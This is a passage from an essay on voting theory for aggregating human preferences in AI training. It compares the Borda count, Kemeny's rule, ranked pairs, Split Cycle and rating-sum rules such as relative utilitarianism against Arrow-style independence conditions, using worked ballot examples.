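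Restricting voters to three rankings, xyz, yzx and zxy, shows much of the reasoning. If a third of the voters hold each ranking, the result is the majority cycle from the three-voter proof of impossibility. The cycle's symmetry again forces a tie between x and y, because a rule that ranked x above y would also have to rank y above z and z above x.

Voters who rank the options xyz or zxy prefer x to y with nothing between them, while voters who rank them yzx prefer y to x with z between them. Under modified IIA, only the sizes of these two groups matter, so x and y tie whenever two-thirds of the voters prefer x to y, regardless of how those voters split between xyz and zxy. By positive responsiveness, x ranks above y if more than two-thirds prefer it and below y if fewer do.

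The Borda count has the same threshold. If a share s of the voters prefer x by one point each, and the remaining 1 − s prefer y by two points each, x leads when s > 2(1 − s), or s > 2/3.

On this domain, modified IIA is equivalent to Arrow's original IIA, because a voter's order of x and y determines whether z lies between them. The Borda count therefore satisfies Arrow's original IIA when voters submit only rankings from this domain. Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi showed in 2006 that this is essentially the only domain of three options on which no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count.

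Once all six rankings are possible, IIA and modified IIA differ, and the three-voter proof of impossibility no longer works. That proof carries the ties from the majority cycle over to a profile with one ballot xyz and two ballots zxy. Modified IIA carries over the tie between x and z, because in both profiles two voters prefer z to x with nothing in between and one prefers x to z with y in between. It doesn't carry over the tie between y and z, because only one voter in the cycle prefers z to y with x in between, while two voters do in the other profile. The rule can therefore rank z above y, as the Borda count does.

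To extend the theorem to all six rankings, Maskin shows that any profile in which the Borda count ties x and y is essentially a mixture of smaller profiles in which x and y tie by symmetry. These smaller profiles are the two cycles and two pairs of opposite rankings, xzy with yzx and xyz with zyx. Ranking consistency and continuity allow him to combine these ties, so x and y must tie wherever the Borda count ties them. Positive responsiveness determines the outcome in all other profiles.

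Ranking consistency is needed to single out the Borda count only when there are three options. For that case, *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) gives rules that satisfy modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality, Pareto and positive responsiveness but are far from the Borda count. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024) shows that with four or more options, the Borda count is the only rule with unrestricted domain that satisfies modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality and Pareto. This result does not require assuming ranking consistency or continuity.

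The result also holds for a finite number of voters, whereas Maskin's proof assumes a continuous population in which shares of the vote can take any value. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) adapts his theorem to finite groups differently, replacing continuity with a condition that small changes in voters' preferences must not affect the outcome too much. A developer who wants to rank hundreds of possible responses and accepts modified IIA therefore has almost no alternative to the Borda count. To prefer another rule, they would have to reject modified IIA, Pareto, or the equal treatment of people and options.

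Peyton Young gave an older characterisation of the Borda count in 1974. Its central condition, consistency, requires that a top option for each of several groups is also a top option for all of them together. For example, if the same response comes first among annotators in India and among annotators in Brazil, it must still come first when their ballots are pooled. The Borda count is consistent because points from separate groups add up. But in 1975 Young showed that every scoring rule, meaning any rule that gives a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot, satisfies consistency together with unrestricted domain, anonymity and neutrality, and that these conditions rule out everything except scoring rules. Plurality is also a scoring rule, with points for first place only, so consistency alone cannot single out the Borda count.

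### Saari's symmetry argument and its critics

The mathematician Donald Saari defends the Borda count without relying on strength of preference. Dana Mackenzie summarized his argument in SIAM News in 2000, in a passage quoted on a critic's web page, *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements*. Saari thinks the result should be a tie when equal numbers of voters hold the three rankings of a cycle, such as xyz, yzx and zxy, and methods that award points for positions produce that tie. He thinks two opposite rankings held by equal numbers of voters, such as xyz and zyx, should also produce a tie, as they do under methods that compare options in pairs. The Borda count is the only method of both types. It gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot, so the option's score equals the total votes it receives across all its pairwise contests.

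Plurality fails Saari's test with opposite rankings because, with one ballot xyz and one ballot zyx, x and z each get one first-place vote and y gets none.

Under majority voting, ballots that form a cycle can change the winner even when they are only part of a larger profile. Suppose three voters rank the options xyz and two rank them yxz. Both majority voting and the Borda count put x first. Now add six voters, two each with the rankings xzy, zyx and yxz. Taken alone, these six ballots are symmetrical between the options. But four of the six new voters prefer y to x, so y now beats x by 6 votes to 5, and it beats z by 7 to 4. Under the Borda count, the new ballots add 6 points to every option, so x stays one point ahead of y.

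Marginal Revolution also cites Saari's observation that the Borda count always ranks a Condorcet winner above a Condorcet loser, an option that loses every pairwise vote. This is because a Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in every contest and so scores above average, while a Condorcet loser scores below average. The Borda count doesn't always rank a Condorcet winner first, and in Scenario 3 the Condorcet winner, y, comes second.

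In *Democracy and Social Choice*, the philosopher Mathias Risse (2003) accepts Saari's mathematics but accuses him of "fallacies in the reasoning about mathematical insights", and maintains that majoritarian democracy is conceptually sound. *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* (Risse, 2005) argues that Saari's defence of the Borda count fails. In the example with eleven voters, four of the six additional voters prefer y to x, and a majoritarian sees no reason to ignore them just because the six ballots together form a cycle. It is easy to accept that a cycle alone should end in a tie, but it is a further claim that adding the cycle to a larger group should not affect the ranking of x and y. The Borda count satisfies this condition, and majority voting does not.

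Whether to keep IIA may depend largely on the purpose of the vote. A primer on Condorcet voting in the *Democracy Reform Primer Series* lists IIA as one of the method's advantages for elections, because voters' feelings about a third candidate should not matter when the serious choice is between two others. Maskin replies that even if strength of preference has no place in elections, it is central to much of welfare economics, where the options are policies. Choosing an AI's objective could resemble either case, depending on whether its designers want to give people an equal say or do them the most good.

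### Do places on a ballot measure strength of preference?

The number of options between x and y depends on the list as well as the person. Suppose people rank a detailed answer and a brief one. If the developer adds five answers of middling length, many people will place all five between the original two, and the difference in points will grow from one to six. If the developer adds five rude answers instead, most people will put them at the bottom, and the difference will stay at one. People's views on detail and brevity are the same in both cases. With a large random sample of responses, the number between any two reflects the share of the whole pool that a person would place there. This measure is more stable, but its unit still depends on the choice of pool.

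The inequality also holds only on average. Someone may place z between x and y and hardly care about any of them. A rule that relies on this tendency can still do better overall, though how much better is an empirical question.

Comparisons between people need a stronger assumption. Under the Borda count, one person who ranks x two places above y exactly cancels two people who rank y one place above x. Maskin acknowledges this in a footnote and points out that these comparisons follow from all his conditions together, though no single condition implies them. In the proof for three rankings, the two-to-one rate comes from balancing the two camps in the symmetrical cycle, and nobody has measured how much anyone in either camp cares. Exchangeability concerns only a single person's values, so for the rate to track welfare, the observer must also assume that different people's values come from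 the same distribution and lie on the same scale. Some economists, following Lionel Robbins, regard comparisons of welfare between people as meaningless.

This rate can give a small minority a great deal of power. In Scenario 3, 34 of the 100 voters could put x above y against the wishes of the other 66. The effect grows with the number of options. If 1,000 annotators rank 1,000 responses, one annotator who puts x first and y last exactly balances 999 who rank y immediately above x. The ballots provide little evidence that this annotator cares 999 times as much. Majority voting also weighs people against one another, but it gives each person one vote on every pair, regardless of the other options.

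Exchangeability is easiest to accept before anyone knows what the options will be. Maskin argues that if a society adopts a voting rule well before using it, x, y and z are mere labels. Even if the options in a particular vote turn out to differ in predictable ways, every assignment of labels to them is equally likely in advance. This argument fits a constitution well, and it also fits a developer who draws several responses independently from the same model, because the order of the responses is arbitrary.

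By the time people vote, though, someone may know a lot about the options, and the Borda count doesn't use that knowledge. The rankings in Scenario 3 fit a case in which z is a copy of x with a small flaw, since every voter ranks z directly below x. All the voters who prefer x to y, and only those voters, would then place z between them, however strong their preferences. The extra 45 points in x's lead over y would reflect only the decision to put z on the list.

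## What does Kemeny's rule gain, and how much independence does it keep?

Kemeny's rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, compares every possible ranking with the ballots and picks the one that agrees with the largest number of voters' pairwise preferences. It ignores how many places apart a voter puts two options. As *Consistent ranking* points out, a voter who ranks x just above y counts for as much on that pair as a voter who ranks x first and y last, whereas the Borda count treats the second voter's preference as much stronger.

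The flawed copy that tipped the Borda count from y to x therefore has no effect under Kemeny's rule. In both Scenario 3 and Scenario 4, majorities prefer y to x, y to z and x to z, so the rule returns y, x, z. Whenever the majorities form a ranking, that ranking wins, because overruling any majority would lose more agreements than it gained. The rule has to overrule a majority only when the majorities form a cycle.

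### The 23 ballots again

The example from Conitzer and colleagues in which three voting rules produce three winners contains such a cycle, with majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A. Four voters rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Each voter has a preference on three pairs, so there are 69 pairwise preferences in all, and each of the six possible rankings agrees with some of them:

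| Ranking | First over second | Second over third | First over third | Total agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCA | 13 | 15 | 11 | 39 |
| CAB | 15 | 12 | 10 | 37 |
| CBA | 10 | 11 | 15 | 36 |
| ABC | 12 | 13 | 8 | 33 |
| BAC | 11 | 8 | 13 | 32 |
| ACB | 8 | 10 | 12 | 30 |

Kemeny's rule chooses BCA. Every ranking contradicts at least one of the three majorities, and BCA contradicts only the narrowest, the one-vote majority for A over B. The Borda count gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so it ranks them CBA, which contradicts both that majority and the majority for B over C.

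Kemeny's rule violates IIA here. If all 23 voters moved C to the bottom of their ballots without changing how they ordered A and B, the cycle would disappear and A would rank above B.

Kemeny's rule also violates Maskin's modified IIA, which the Borda count satisfies. Suppose only the four CAB voters move C to the bottom, changing their ballots to ABC. C is not between A and B on those ballots before or after the change, so modified IIA requires the relative order of A and B to stay the same. But A now beats C by 12 to 11 and still beats B, and the Kemeny ranking changes from BCA to ABC. Under the Borda count, B leads A by 4 points both before and after the change.

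### What local IIA protects

Kemeny's rule keeps a different part of independence, which Peyton Young called local IIA. If we remove the top or bottom option in the collective ranking from every ballot and apply the rule again, the other options stay in the same order. Like menu consistency, local IIA is about changing the set of options while everybody's preferences stay fixed.

To see why, suppose the rule ranks B first. The preferences involving B then contribute the same number of agreements however the other options are arranged, so the order of the others must be the best one for those options alone. Otherwise, the rule would have put B on top of the better order. The same argument works when B is last.

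In the example, removing B leaves C ahead of A by 15 to 8, and removing A leaves B ahead of C by 13 to 10. Both results match the original Kemeny ranking, BCA. The Borda count fails whether the first or the last option is removed. It ranks the options CBA, but removing A puts B ahead of C, and removing C puts A ahead of B.

Instant-runoff voting has half of this protection. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) splits local IIA into independence at the top and independence at the bottom. It shows that rules which repeatedly eliminate the weakest option satisfy independence at the bottom, because removing the option that would be eliminated first doesn't affect the later rounds. Removing the winner, however, can change the order of the remaining options. In the version of Maskin's Republican example where Kasich is eliminated first, the final order is Trump, Rubio, Kasich, but if Trump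 withdraws, Kasich beats Rubio by 65 per cent to 35.

Since options can be removed from the ends repeatedly, local IIA means that any unbroken stretch of the ranking keeps its order when the options outside it are removed. For two adjacent options, this means that a majority never prefers the lower one to the higher one. Adding an option that ends up first or last also leaves the order of the existing ones unchanged, apart from how the rule breaks ties.

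Options in the middle have no such protection. If C drops out of the ranking BCA, only the one-vote majority for A over B remains, so A moves ahead of B.

### Combining Condorcet's principle with consistency

Condorcet's principle requires a rule to put first any option that beats every other option head-to-head. Consistency requires that if separate groups choose the same winner, that option also wins when their votes are pooled. Young and Levenglick (1977) proved in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* that no rule can satisfy both when there are three or more options.

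For example, Kemeny's rule puts B first on the 23 ballots. It also puts B first for a separate group of nine voters, five with the ranking BAC and four with ABC. When the two groups are combined, the 32 voters split 16 to 16 between A and B, and both A and B beat C, so A and B tie for first place. Any rule that follows Condorcet's principle must let A share the victory, even though each group chose B alone.

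Young and Levenglick found that the conflict disappears if consistency applies to whole rankings. Two groups that arrive at the same complete ranking must then arrive at it again when they vote together. The two groups in the example agree on B but have the rankings BCA and BAC, so the condition doesn't apply to them. Kemeny's rule satisfies the condition because agreements add across groups, so a ranking with the most agreements in each group also has the most in the combined group.

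They proved that Kemeny's rule is the only rule that is neutral, consistent in this sense, and Condorcet. A Condorcet rule never ranks y directly above x when a majority prefers x to y. If the vote between them is tied and they are adjacent in the result, swapping them must give an equally good result.

The proof first shows that the result can depend only on the majority margins. Suppose two groups of voters have the same margin on every pair, and add a third group whose margins cancel theirs. Combining the third group with either of the first two produces a tie on every pair, so all rankings are equally good. By consistency, adding such a tied group to other voters doesn't change the result. If all three groups vote, the result must match the first group's, since the second and third cancel out. It must also match the second group's, since the first and third cancel out. The first two groups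 therefore have the same result.

With three options, Young and Levenglick then break the margins down into a few simple patterns. One is the symmetrical cycle, where neutrality and the Condorcet condition allow only a tie between xyz, yzx and zxy. Consistency extends these results to every mixture of the patterns. For four or more options, they use the geometry of convex sets to show that no other rule satisfies the conditions.

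Young proved in 1988 that Kemeny's rule is the only rule that treats voters alike and options alike, respects unanimity, and satisfies both local IIA and consistency for rankings. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* restates this second characterisation. A developer who wants all of these properties must use Kemeny's rule and accept that an option two groups both rank first may lose first place when their votes are combined, if the groups disagree about the rest.

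### The most likely true ranking

Condorcet had a further reason for following majorities. He thought of voters as judges who are trying to find the correct answer and sometimes get it wrong. Suppose there is a true ranking of the options, and on each pair every voter independently gets the order right with the same probability p, which is above one half. If a ranking is true, the probability of the observed votes is proportional to

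p^(number of agreements) × (1 − p)^(number of disagreements).

Since p is larger than 1 − p, this is highest for the ranking with the most agreements. Kemeny's rule therefore gives the maximum likelihood estimate, the ranking that makes the ballots most probable. Independent judgments could make a ballot circular, but excluding such ballots scales every ranking's likelihood by the same amount, so it doesn't change which rankings are more likely than others.

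In the example, BCA has two more agreements and two fewer disagreements than CAB. With p at 60 per cent, the ballots are therefore (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25, times as probable if BCA is the true ranking as they are if CAB is. If all six rankings were equally likely before the vote, BCA has a probability of about 52 per cent after it.

The most likely ranking need not start with the option most likely to be best. An option's probability of being best is the sum of the probabilities of the two rankings that put it first. With p at 60 per cent, that probability is about 55 per cent for B and 39 per cent for C. With p at 52 per cent, C is slightly ahead, by 38 per cent to 36, and the order switches when p is about 54 per cent. So for a developer who needs only the best response and not the whole order, the Borda count's winner, C, is the better choice here when individual judgments are only a little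 better than guesses, although BCA is still the most likely ranking.

The model also assumes that people are equally likely to make a mistake on every pair. It seems more plausible that they misrank two good answers more often than a good answer and a terrible one, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Other models of error lead to other voting rules, so the likelihood argument supports Kemeny's rule only to the extent that its model of error is right.

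Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, object to applying this whole approach to AI alignment because people may disagree over values or priorities, and then no amount of extra data would reveal a correct ranking. They propose judging each aggregation method by the conditions it satisfies, as Arrow did.

Ballots can provide some evidence of which case applies. If voters are trying to identify a single true ranking, small errors should be more common than complete reversals. In the example, four voters submit ACB, the exact reverse of BCA, and nobody submits BAC, which is one swap from BCA. The example is small and invented, but a similar pattern among real annotators would suggest that they hold different views.

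The objection undermines one justification for Kemeny's rule but not its characterisations, which assume nothing about truth. In *Optimal Group Decisions*, Young contrasts the view that a vote should find the correct decision with the view that it should reach a fair compromise between values, and argues that both lead to the same method under suitable conditions. A developer can therefore use Kemeny's rule for both factual and moral questions, but has to defend it differently for each.

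It is debatable whether Kemeny's rule produces a fair compromise. If 60 per cent of voters submit the ranking ABC and 40 per cent submit its reverse, the rule returns ABC, and the minority loses on all three pairs. The rule minimises the sum of the distances to the ballots, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. This gives a kind of median. Kemeny also considered minimising the sum of the squared distances, which gives a kind of mean and penalises rankings that are very far from some voters' ballots.

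For the 60–40 split, the squared version chooses a ranking one swap away from the majority's, either ACB or BAC. For the 23 ballots, it chooses CAB. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) characterises this version by neutrality, consistency for rankings, continuity and a condition on profiles with only two rankings. Kemeny left open whether to use the median (the standard rule) or the mean (the squared version). Young and Levenglick preferred the median because the mean can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first, but that argument will be less convincing to someone who thinks a bare majority should not settle every pair.

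### Overruling large majorities

Kemeny's rule follows every majority when there is no cycle, but it can overrule very large majorities when there is one. *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes* (2023) shows that, with n options, x is certain to rank above y if more than a share 1 − 1/n of the voters prefer x to y. For an even number of options, a majority of up to 1 − 2/n can lose. This means a majority of 80 per cent can lose with 10 options, and 99.8 per cent with 1,000.

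This happens in the circular profile of 21 people and 21 options, where every ranking contradicts at least one of the 20-to-1 majorities.

The Borda count has the same threshold. A voter who prefers x to y gives x at least one point more than y, and a voter who prefers y to x gives y at most n − 1 points more than x. So x is certain to score higher than y only if the voters who prefer x outnumber those who prefer y by more than n − 1 to one, which means a share above 1 − 1/n. Kemeny's rule therefore has no better worst case on a single pair. Its advantage is that it overrules a majority only when other majorities conflict with it, while the Borda count also does so in profiles like Scenario 3, where there is no conflict.

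How much this matters for AI depends on how often real preferences contain large cycles. If they contain few, Kemeny's rule will mostly behave like pairwise majority voting, which satisfies IIA wherever it produces a ranking. The theorem only limits the damage when cycles occur, and gives no reason to expect them to be rare.

### The cost of finding the ranking

Checking every ranking quickly becomes impractical as the number of options grows. Three options have 6 rankings, 10 have about 3.6 million, and 20 have more than two billion billion. A faster method works out the best order of every subset of the options, starting with the smallest. There are about a million subsets for 20 options, but more than 10^30 for 100.

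There is probably no method for finding a Kemeny ranking that is fast in all cases. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast general algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have none. The difficulty comes from the number of options, not the number of voters. Dwork, Kumar, Naor and Sivakumar showed in 2001 that the problem is already NP-hard with four voters, so hiring fewer annotators would not make it tractable.

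Many real cases are easier. If every option in some group beats every option outside it, the Kemeny ranking puts the whole group first, since moving its members to the top can only add agreements. One can then rank each group separately, and only options in the same cycles need a search. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) reports that finding the winner is also easy when preferences are single-peaked on a tree, a looser requirement than being single-peaked on a line.

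The Kemeny ranking can also be approximated. The ballot with the fewest total disagreements with the others has at most twice the minimum total, because the number of disagreements between two ballots is never more than the sum of their disagreements with the Kemeny ranking. In 2007, Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy gave an algorithm that gets within any chosen percentage of the minimum in polynomial time, though the time grows steeply as the percentage shrinks.

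However, a ranking with close to the fewest disagreements can still differ from the optimal one. BCA has the minimum, 30 disagreements with the 23 ballots, and the Borda ranking CBA has 33. An approximation that allows 10 per cent more than the minimum could therefore return CBA, which makes C the winner and puts it directly above B although a majority prefers B. The exact rule satisfies local IIA and the Condorcet condition, but a developer who approximates it can't assume that either still holds.

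None of this is much of an obstacle for short lists. A computer could find the exact result if a citizens' assembly ranked 20 principles for a constitution, or if a developer ranked 10 sampled responses to a prompt. The rule needs only the number of people who prefer each option in each pair, so no annotator has to rank the full list. But a reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared.

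Ge and colleagues study a version of Kemeny's rule for this setting, where each response's score is a weighted sum of its numerical features. Their linear Kemeny rule chooses the weights whose ranking has the fewest disagreements with the voters. It follows all the majorities whenever some set of weights can do so, and it remains consistent for rankings. However, it can overrule a unanimous preference, which the ordinary Kemeny rule never does.

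In the counterexample, six voters rank 20 options. Every voter ranks one pair in the same order. The other 18 options form six groups of three, and in each group five voters share one order and the other voter has the reverse. The features are set up so that no weights can match the majority order on the pair and all six groups at once, because the required inequalities form a cycle. Reversing a group of three loses four agreements on each of its three pairs, or 12 in total. Reversing the unanimous pair loses only 6, so the rule reverses that pair.

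Ge and colleagues show that if the rule is forbidden to overrule unanimity, it loses its consistency for rankings. Training is also awkward because the rule counts each wrongly ordered pair as one error, no matter how wrong the scores are. Its loss function is therefore not convex, and small changes to the weights often leave the error count unchanged. Standard reward models avoid this problem by using a smooth loss, which amounts to a different aggregation rule.

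### Ranked pairs and Split Cycle

Other rules that start from majorities are much easier to compute. Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In the example, it accepts C over A, with a margin of 7, then B over C, with a margin of 3. It then rejects A over B and returns BCA, the same ranking as Kemeny's rule.

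Ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule can give different rankings when there are four options. Suppose Y beats Z by 20 votes and W by 18, X beats Y by 10, Z beats X by 8, W beats X by 6, and Z beats W by 2. Ranked pairs accepts the three largest majorities, rejects the next two and returns XYZW. The rejected majorities have a combined margin of 14. Kemeny's rule returns YZWX because overruling only the majority for X over Y, which has a margin of 10, removes every cycle.

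Without W on the list, both rules would have returned XYZ. Under Kemeny's rule, adding W moves X from first place to last, although W only comes third. W has much the same results against X and Y as Z does, so the cycle through W repeats the one through Z, and Kemeny's rule counts the conflict twice. Ranked pairs resists such duplication better and also satisfies local IIA. It rejects a majority preference only when a chain of accepted ones runs the other way. No such chain can pass through the top or bottom option of the final ranking, so removing either option leaves the others in the same order. Young's second characterisation implies that ranked pairs violates consistency for rankings.

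Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit's Split Cycle rule gives up the complete ranking instead. In every majority cycle, it discards the majority with the smallest margin. An option defeats another if its majority over that option is never discarded, and the undefeated options win. In the example, B defeats C and C defeats A, but the majority for A over B is discarded, so neither A nor B defeats the other. B wins as the only undefeated option.

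Holliday and Pacuit characterised Split Cycle in 2021 using a weakened form of Arrow's independence condition called coherent IIA. If x defeats y and voters' preferences between the two stay the same, x must still defeat y when other options are removed or when majorities on other pairs shrink or disappear. A third option can therefore protect y only by creating or strengthening a conflict between majorities. Among the rules that satisfy coherent IIA and five other standard conditions, Split Cycle produces the most defeats.

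Split Cycle keeps a part of independence that Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs both lose. If a majority prefers A to B, other options such as C can stop A from defeating B, but they can never make B defeat A. Holliday and Kelley argue for this restriction.

A group choosing one of several responses can use such a result directly, although with more options, several may be undefeated. Turning the result into a reward model is harder because if B scores higher than C, and C scores higher than A, then B also scores higher than A, even though 12 of the 23 voters prefer A to B and Split Cycle leaves that pair undecided.

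## Do rules that add up ratings avoid the problem?

A reward model gives every response a number, so a developer could also ask people to rate each option and add up the ratings. The rating a person gives x need not depend on any other option. The Borda count and other positional scoring rules also add up numbers, but the points depend on each option's place on a ballot, so a third option can push x down a place and change its points. All these rules therefore violate IIA, except the one that gives every place the same points and always ends in a tie.

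Suppose Ann rates reply x at 9 out of 10 and reply y at 7, while Ben rates x at 4 and y at 8. Then y leads by 15 to 13, however Ann and Ben rate other replies. Adding ratings therefore satisfies a version of IIA for ratings, which requires the collective order of x and y to stay the same whenever each person's ratings of x and y stay the same. Arrow's original condition is stricter, because it lets the collective order of x and y depend only on how each person orders them. Adding ratings violates that condition. If Ann lowered y from 7 to 2, she and Ben would each still order x and y as before, but x would now lead by 13 to 10.

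Arrow deliberately left ratings out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Late in life he was more open to a related idea, in which voters sort candidates into three or four classes, such as "very good" and "bad". He described this kind of voting in a 2012 interview and said his theorem did not cover it.

### When each person has a separate scale

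Adding ratings makes sense only if a point from Ann is worth as much as a point from Ben. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that without this assumption, Arrow's impossibility returns, even though the rule receives much more than rankings. Suppose each person's ratings measure the strength of that person's preferences, but their zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A rule that respects this must give the same collective ranking if we multiply all of Ann's ratings by a positive constant, or add a constant to them, without changing Ben's.

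If Ann rates x at 10 and y at 6, multiplying by 1.5 and subtracting 8 turns her ratings into 7 and 1. The same kind of rescaling can turn any two numbers that put x above y into any other two that do. So if a rule doesn't depend on the choice of scale and compares x and y using only their ratings, it can depend only on which of the two each person rates higher. That leaves only rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies.

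A third option changes this. If Ann also rates w at 2, the gap between x and y equals the gap between y and w, and the two gaps stay equal however we rescale her ratings. But IIA forbids a rule from using w to rank x and y. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) opens by quoting the same conclusion, that anyone who bases comparisons between people on their preferences alone has to violate IIA.

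A rule that adds ratings needs a one-point gap to mean the same for everybody, but it doesn't need everyone's scale to start at the same point. If Ann rates every reply 3 points higher than Ben would, every total rises by 3 and the order stays the same.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

The main argument for adding utilities, rather than multiplying them or looking only at the worst-off person, is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem uses lotteries to put numbers on preferences. Suppose someone likes x best and w least, and is indifferent between getting y for certain and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of x and a 40 per cent chance of w. If we set x at 1 and w at 0, y is worth 0.6. These numbers are called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and a person whose preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory always prefers the lottery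 with the higher expected utility.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state the modern form of the theorem. It assumes that each individual's and the group's preferences over lotteries satisfy those axioms. It also assumes a strong version of Pareto: the group is indifferent between two lotteries if everybody is, and it prefers one of them if somebody does and nobody prefers the other. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. The weights are positive and unique if, for each person, there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent.

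By Pareto, the group's value for a lottery can depend only on the expected utility it gives each person. Tossing a coin to choose between two lotteries averages their expected utilities for each person, and it must also average their values for the group. Only a linear function averages in this way, so the group's value must be a weighted sum of individual expected utilities.

The assumption most open to dispute is that the group's preferences follow expected utility theory. Suppose x gives Ann 1 and Ben 0, and y does the reverse. Under this assumption, a group that is indifferent between x and y must also be indifferent between either of them and a coin toss to choose one, even though the toss gives Ann and Ben an equal chance. Anyone who thinks the toss is fairer has to reject expected utility theory for the group. A language model can randomise between replies, so its developer might well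 face this choice.

Harsanyi's theorem also does not determine the weights. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) points out that if there are at least as many people as outcomes, almost any collective utility function is a weighted sum of their individual utility functions for some choice of weights. The theorem then rules out almost nothing unless the Pareto condition excludes negative weights. The weights can also change when people's preferences change. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) notes that a planner could give almost no weight to people whose preferences show "bad taste", or extra weight to unusual preferences to protect minorities, and still satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions.

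Sen and John Weymark raised the deeper objection that choices between lotteries show which lottery a person prefers, but infinitely many numerical scales represent the same preferences. If someone's well-being is the square root of their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the sum in the theorem is not a sum of well-being. Karni and Weymark accept that no theorem can solve this problem, so they make an explicit value judgment that differences in these utilities, scaled from 0 to 1, are the right measure of how much people gain and lose. This treats everyone as equally capable of well-being, even if they aren't.

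### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism, the rule that Karni and Weymark defend, sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, and then adds the results. The scaling gives everybody the same range, but it also makes each person's numbers depend on the list of options. In this example, z is missing at first and then joins the list:

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Scaled total without z | Scaled total with z |
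|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| y | 6 | 10 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| z | 0 | 20 | – | 1.0 |
| w | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without z, y wins. Including z stretches person 2's scale to 20, which shrinks their gap in favour of y over x from 0.6 to 0.3. Person 1's gap in favour of x stays at 0.4, so x now wins, even though neither person has changed their mind about x or y and z comes third. Adding the original numbers would have kept y ahead of x, 16 to 14, but z would have beaten both with 20.

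Adding a reply that both people like less than x and y can also reverse the order of those two. Suppose the developer adds v instead of z. Person 1 finds v as useless as w, and person 2 finds it offensive and rates it −10. Person 2's scale now runs from −10 to 10, which puts x at 0.7 and y at 1. The totals are 1.7 for x and 1.6 for y, so x now ranks above y. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Arrow noticed in 1951 that scaling from 0 to 1 makes a ranking sensitive to such inferior options.

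Strictly speaking, the table's example of adding an option violates menu independence, the condition that changing which options are available doesn't change the order of the others. The rule also violates Arrow's condition. If z is on the list throughout and person 2's value for it rises from 0 to 20, the totals for x and y change exactly as they do in the table.

Dhillon and Mertens showed that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's conditions for preferences over lotteries. The main change is that IIA no longer requires the rule to ignore how strong people's preferences are. Brandl illustrates this with two people and three options. The first person values f, g and h at 1, 0 and α, and the second values them at 0, 1 and α. Arrow's IIA requires the same collective ranking for every α between 0 and 1, but it seems reasonable to rank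 h last when α is close to 0 and first when it is close to 1. Relative utilitarianism ranks h first whenever α is above one half. The Borda count ties all three options for every such α, because the two ballots are always f, h, g and g, h, f.

In place of IIA, Dhillon and Mertens require independence of redundant alternatives. An option is redundant if some lottery over the others is exactly as good for everybody. In the example, an option worth 5 to person 1 and 2 to person 2 is redundant, because an even chance of x or w is worth the same to each. If people's opinions of a redundant option change but it remains redundant, the order of the other options must stay the same. Option z is not redundant, because it is worth more than 10 to person 2 and no lottery over x, y and w is. An exact copy of x is always redundant. A slightly flawed copy would usually change the scales very little, but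 it could change the result of a Borda count.

Later work has corrected parts of this literature without overturning the 1999 theorem. Amrita Dhillon published a separate derivation of relative utilitarianism in 1998, but *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) showed that one of the results it relies on is false. Karni and Weymark say it is an open question whether that derivation can be correct. Börgers and Choo found one false remark in the 1999 paper, that a weak monotonicity condition is enough to make each person's weight depend only on that person's own preferences. An example in the same paper contradicts this, because its weights depend on how many people share the same preferences. The theorem assumes continuity, which rules out such weights. Börgers and Choo also give a simpler proof, which requires at least three people and more than six times as many options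 as people. A language model can easily produce 6,001 replies for 1,000 annotators to consider, though so many options would be strange in an election.

### Which options should set the scale?

With only two options, scaling ratings from 0 to 1 amounts to a majority vote, because everybody gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other. An example by the economist David Pearce shows why that can be a mistake. Peitler and Schlag (2024) use it to argue against IIA in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. Under option x, four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Scaled over these two options, x wins four to one.

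Peitler and Schlag add four imaginary options, in each of which one of the first four children dies instead. Including these options shows how little the extra toy matters, because it is now a tiny part of each child's scale. If it is worth 0.001, the four children together favour x by 0.004, while the fifth favours y by almost 1.

They then prove two theorems about this choice. Both assume that the group's preferences satisfy expected utility theory, respect strong Pareto and treat people alike. If opinions about unavailable options must not count, the rule has to scale over the available options, and adding an option can then reorder the rest. If the order must stay the same when the available options change, the rule has to scale over all possible options, and opinions about unavailable ones then count. Neither rule satisfies IIA in Arrow's pairwise sense.

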